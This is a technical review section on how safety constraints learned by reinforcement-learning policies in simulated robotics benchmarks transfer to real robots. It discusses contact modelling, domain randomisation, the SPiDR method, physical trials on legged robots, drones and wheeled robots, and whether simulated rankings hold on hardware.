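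## How far simulated safety carries over to real robots

A policy that stays under a cost threshold in simulation can still exceed it on a real robot. The robot may move differently from its simulated version, and its sensors may miss things that the simulator reports exactly. The cost function may also be a poor measure of what causes harm.

### Body, sensors and harm

These suites are usually best at simulating the robot's body. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, Ant has to walk on jointed legs, but it receives ready-made sensor readings for each kind of object, and the main danger is a circle on the floor that it cannot detect by touch. Ray and colleagues described Safety Gym's contents as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them.

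| Task | Body | Sensing | Unsafe event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point among hazards (Safety Gym) | Moves only in a plane, so it cannot tip over | Computed from the objects' positions | Being inside a circle |
| Ant with a speed limit (Safety-Gymnasium) | Jointed legs that push against the floor | Exact joint angles and speeds | Exceeding half of PPO's top speed |
| Quadrotor near a boundary (safe-control-gym) | Flies in a vertical plane, with optional wind | Exact or noisy position, speed and tilt | Crossing the boundary |

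Of these three unsafe events, only the quadrotor's would mean much the same thing in a laboratory, where the boundary could be the wall of a flight arena.

Safety Gym's default lidar always detects a hazard behind a pillar, and no real robot has such a sensor. A real lidar measures the distance to whatever its beam hits first. It would probably miss a circle painted on the floor, and it could not tell a vase from a pillar without extra software. Safety Gym also offers ray-traced readings, but Ray and colleagues preferred the default's simpler calculation because it works better for some objects.

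A physical version of Point would therefore need a camera and recognition software to produce these readings. Any mistake by that software could lead to unsafe steps that were not counted in simulation.

### How engines approximate a collision

When two hard objects collide, their surfaces deform slightly and push each other apart, often within a few thousandths of a second. A physics engine approximates this by representing each object as a simple shape, picking a few points where the shapes touch or overlap, and computing forces at those points.

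Ordinary MuJoCo, which runs on the CPU, and MJX share the same basic contact model, but they can still get different results from the same collision:

- They use different routines to find the contact points between some shapes, so two boxes may touch at different points.
- MuJoCo normally calculates with 64-bit numbers and MJX with 32-bit ones, which round more coarsely.
- Both compute the forces by repeatedly improving a guess, up to a set number of times. MuJoCo's documentation advises MJX users to lower this number as far as they can while the simulation stays stable, on the grounds that accurate forces matter less in reinforcement learning.

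Most of these differences are tiny, but a collision can amplify them. If a robot clips the corner of a vase, a small shift in the contact point can determine whether the vase spins away or slides along in front of the robot, which changes how many steps have a cost.

Contact costs also depend on how soft the simulated contact is. If a mass $m$ hits an ideal spring of stiffness $k$ at speed $v$, the duration of the contact and the peak force are

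$$t=\pi\sqrt{m/k},\qquad F_{\max}=v\sqrt{mk}.$$

With a quarter of the stiffness, the contact lasts twice as long and the peak force halves. At a cost of 1 per step of contact, the total cost would roughly double even though the blow is gentler. Conversely, if a suite checks for contact only at the end of each environment step, a hard, brief bounce can fall between two checks and add no cost.

*CLASH* (2026) compared MuJoCo's predictions with real impacts. A Franka robot arm held one block and struck another with it while 16 cameras recorded the motion. The researchers chose MuJoCo because they considered it the most accurate simulator for collisions, but a learned collision model fine-tuned on a small amount of real data predicted the results better. The researchers attribute MuJoCo's larger errors to effects it does not model.

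Costs for entering an area should be less sensitive to these errors, at least for a robot like Point. With a legged robot, even the position depends on every contact between its feet and the floor.

### Domain randomisation

The usual way to prepare a policy for an inaccurate simulator is domain randomisation, which means training it on many versions of the simulator with different masses, friction, motor strengths or delays. If $\xi$ stands for one set of these properties, the constrained problem becomes

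$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[J_r(\pi,\xi)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[J_c(\pi,\xi)\bigr]\le d.$$

Training on versions of the simulation with different masses keeps the policy from relying on one exact mass, but the cost threshold then applies to the average over all versions. If the threshold is 25, a policy with a cost of 10 in half of the versions and 40 in the other half passes, because its average is 25. A real robot that behaves like the second half would exceed the threshold by 60%.

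As, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SPiDR* on level 2 of Safety Gym's Goal task, which they rewrote for MJX. They randomised the Point robot's motor strength during training. In the test, they also made the robot up to 5% heavier and reduced the damping of its movements by up to 40%. The policies exceeded the cost threshold whether they were trained with or without domain randomisation. A policy can therefore fail a standard task after fairly ordinary changes to the physics, even if the hazards and sensors stay the same.

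More randomisation does not necessarily help. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still broke the constraint. The test car had tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour that the training model left out, and varying the throttle setting cannot reproduce the effect of a sliding tyre.

Their own method, SPiDR, makes the policy more cautious where the simulator is least certain. At each step, it tries the same action in several randomised versions and measures how much the predicted next states differ. It then adds this disagreement $v$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the cost:

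$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

When a robot is about to stumble, small differences in friction or mass lead to very different next states, so the penalised cost rises. The reason for adding such a penalty is a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}\le C_{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

Here $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average simulated cost, $D$ is the average distance between the simulated and real next states, and $L$ measures how sharply future cost can change between states. Both costs are discounted by $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound multiplies $D$ by $99L$, so a small error per step can allow a large difference in total cost.

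Nobody can measure $D$ without the real robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulations instead. This works only if the real robot is reasonably similar to the simulated ones. If every simulation leaves out the same effect, their predictions may agree but still be wrong. SPiDR stayed under the threshold in the race-car test, where the training model had this problem, but one test doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

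### Trials on physical robots

Policies trained with MJX on MuJoCo Playground, a collection of robot tasks that Zakka and colleagues released in 2025, have worked on real four-legged robots, humanoids, hands and arms without further training on the hardware. The tasks have no cost separate from the reward and no cost threshold, so a successful transfer shows that a robot can walk or handle objects, but not that it meets a safety limit.

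Physical tests with explicit constraints are less common. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly validated constrained methods on simulated benchmarks, without showing that they transfer to real robots. It cites an exception by Lee and colleagues, who found that separating constraints from rewards improved transfer for four-legged robots. The paper's own policy worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, although its constraints were meant to make the robot move smoothly.

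As and colleagues added a safety constraint to Playground's walking task for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The cost is 1 if any joint goes beyond 75% of its limit in either direction, because legs that swing too far can hit each other and cause a fall or damage. They chose this cost partly because the Go1 measures its joint angles accurately, so the cost means nearly the same thing in simulation and on the real robot. They also trained a remote-controlled race car, with a cost for hitting obstacles that grows with the car's kinetic energy.

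The cost was measured in ten trials per policy on the Go1 and five on the car. On both robots, policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost threshold in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while those trained with SPiDR met it in both settings. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward when they moved to the real robot, so walking transferred about equally well with either method, but only SPiDR still met the joint constraint. Good walking on a real robot is therefore poor evidence that its safety training worked.

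SPiDR's success depended on the weight $\lambda$. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the threshold. The first trial is safe only if the starting value is large enough, and choosing that value requires some idea of how accurate the simulator is. A simpler fix, lowering the threshold during training, failed on the car. Even with a training threshold of 0, the policy was unsafe on the track because the algorithm had not satisfied such a strict constraint in training.

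*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) later tested SPiDR on pairs of simulated environments, with one in each pair deliberately too optimistic. SPiDR stayed safe in all of them but earned less reward than a new method that tests each policy before deploying it. These tests can require more data to certify a policy when the gap between simulation and reality is larger or the safety margin in simulation is smaller.

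*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest physical trial. Its method limits conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes, instead of the average cost of all episodes. In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 98.3% of runs and collided in the other 1.7%. In 500 trials on a real Jackal, a four-wheeled robot, it reached its goal in 90.0%, so the failure rate was about six times as high as in simulation.

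Their "safety rate", however, was almost the same in simulation (99.1%) and on the robot (99.2%). This rate measures the share of situations in which every action the policy might take, given a limited sensor error, stays within set safety margins, not the number of collisions. It may be a useful check on the network, but it evidently did not capture whatever made the real robot fail more often.

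Researchers have also tested safe policies on the Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used safe-control-gym to train PPO with a safety filter, which plans several steps ahead and corrects any action that might lead to a violation. In a later simulation that included the drone's internal software, the filter cut violations during training from 47.7% of steps to as little as 2.7%. They then flew each of five controllers five times on a real drone, always with the filter on. The best controller trained with the filter earned a return of 316, compared with 264 for plain PPO. They reported tracking and smoothness for these flights, but not the number of violations.

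The filter's guarantee also depends on its model's prediction error staying within a set limit. The largest error was 0.0205 in the first simulated experiments and 0.1267 in the experiments with the real drone, although the two used different models. Because the larger figure came from outliers, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set this limit at 0.0515, so the guarantee did not cover the largest errors they had measured. They also tried CPO in simulation, and it failed to learn the quadrotor task.

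Mestres and colleagues flew a Crazyflie drone among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. During training, they randomised the drone's thrust, drag and delays. They report that the real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but do not compare violation rates in flight with those in simulation.

### Do simulated rankings hold on hardware?

These failures would matter less if benchmarks only had to rank algorithms. Comparing PPO-Lagrangian with CPO does not require knowing the exact safety cost of either on a real robot. If a simulator underestimates every cost by a third, the ranking by cost stays the same. Simulation also lets more people take part, which is why Yuan and colleagues left real robots out of their original safe-control-gym study.

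This argument is reasonable for large differences between algorithms, but a cost threshold can reverse a ranking even when the simulator makes the same relative error for both policies. Suppose one policy has a simulated cost of 24, another has a cost of 12, and the first earns slightly more reward. With a threshold of 25, the first ranks higher. If real costs are 50% higher, they become 36 and 18, so only the second policy stays under the threshold and it now ranks higher. Lagrangian methods are especially vulnerable because they push the cost towards the threshold and leave little margin.

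A competition based on safe-control-gym shows another way for rankings to change. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, describe how teams wrote controllers to fly a Crazyflie through a series of gates. Before the competition, the organisers flew seven test controllers 30 times each, and the real and simulated paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average. They then ranked the three finalists by flight time, counting only flights without collisions or other violations:

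| Team | Simulated levels 0 and 1 | Simulated levels 2 and 3 | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| USTC | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Ekuflie | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| H² | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

At every simulated level, only one of the three pairs of teams was in the same order as on the real drone. Random ordering would match half the pairs on average. Ekuflie dropped mainly because its controller needed long calculations. The simulator paused during them, while a real drone keeps moving.

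Three teams are too few for a firm conclusion, all three used planning and control methods instead of reinforcement learning, and their ranking mostly reflects speed. Teetaert and colleagues considered the transfer effective, particularly for safety, but they compared only ten real flights per finalist. In Ekuflie's own simulated tests, 2% of flights ended in a collision. At that rate, there would be an 82% chance of no collisions in ten real flights.

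As and colleagues found a similar change when they compared two learning methods, SPiDR and RAMU. RAMU, an earlier method for coping with inaccurate simulators, did about as well as SPiDR on several simulated tasks. On the real Go1 robot, RAMU followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison was somewhat unfair to RAMU, which had trained without domain randomisation.

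The most direct test of simulated safety rankings comes from outside constrained reinforcement learning. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The networks performed household tasks in Nvidia's Isaac Sim and on a real Franka arm, and were scored by the same safety rules in both, such as not spilling or tipping things over. They ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.88 for the rate of completing a task safely, but only 0.09 for the rate of violations.

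This suggests that simulation can predict which policies are competent without predicting how often they act unsafely. The number of real trials may also have been too small to measure violation rates well. A low violation rate can again mean that the robot did very little. Before fine-tuning, the policies that Peng and colleagues tested in simulation seemed safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but broke a rule in 30% to 54% of the runs in which they touched an object.

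For Safety Gym's simpler tasks, it would be fairly cheap to test directly whether safety carries over to a real robot. Ray and colleagues note that the simulated Car resembles the simple robots used in education. Researchers could mark circles on a floor, track a real car with an overhead camera, and count unsafe steps by the same rule as in the simulator. They would need policies from several algorithms, with several seeds each, plus unconstrained PPO to check that the cost threshold is binding on the real floor. They could first give the policy exact positions from the camera, then repeat the test with sensors on the car, to separate errors in the simulated body from errors in the simulated sensing. Measuring collision forces would show whether the cost signal reflects damage.

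Such a test would need far more trials than most of these studies used. Ten trials without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Researchers would need about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that collides in 5% of trials from one that collides in 10%. He and colleagues ran 500 trials with a small wheeled robot, which suggests that a test of this size is feasible on such a robot, at least for a few policies.
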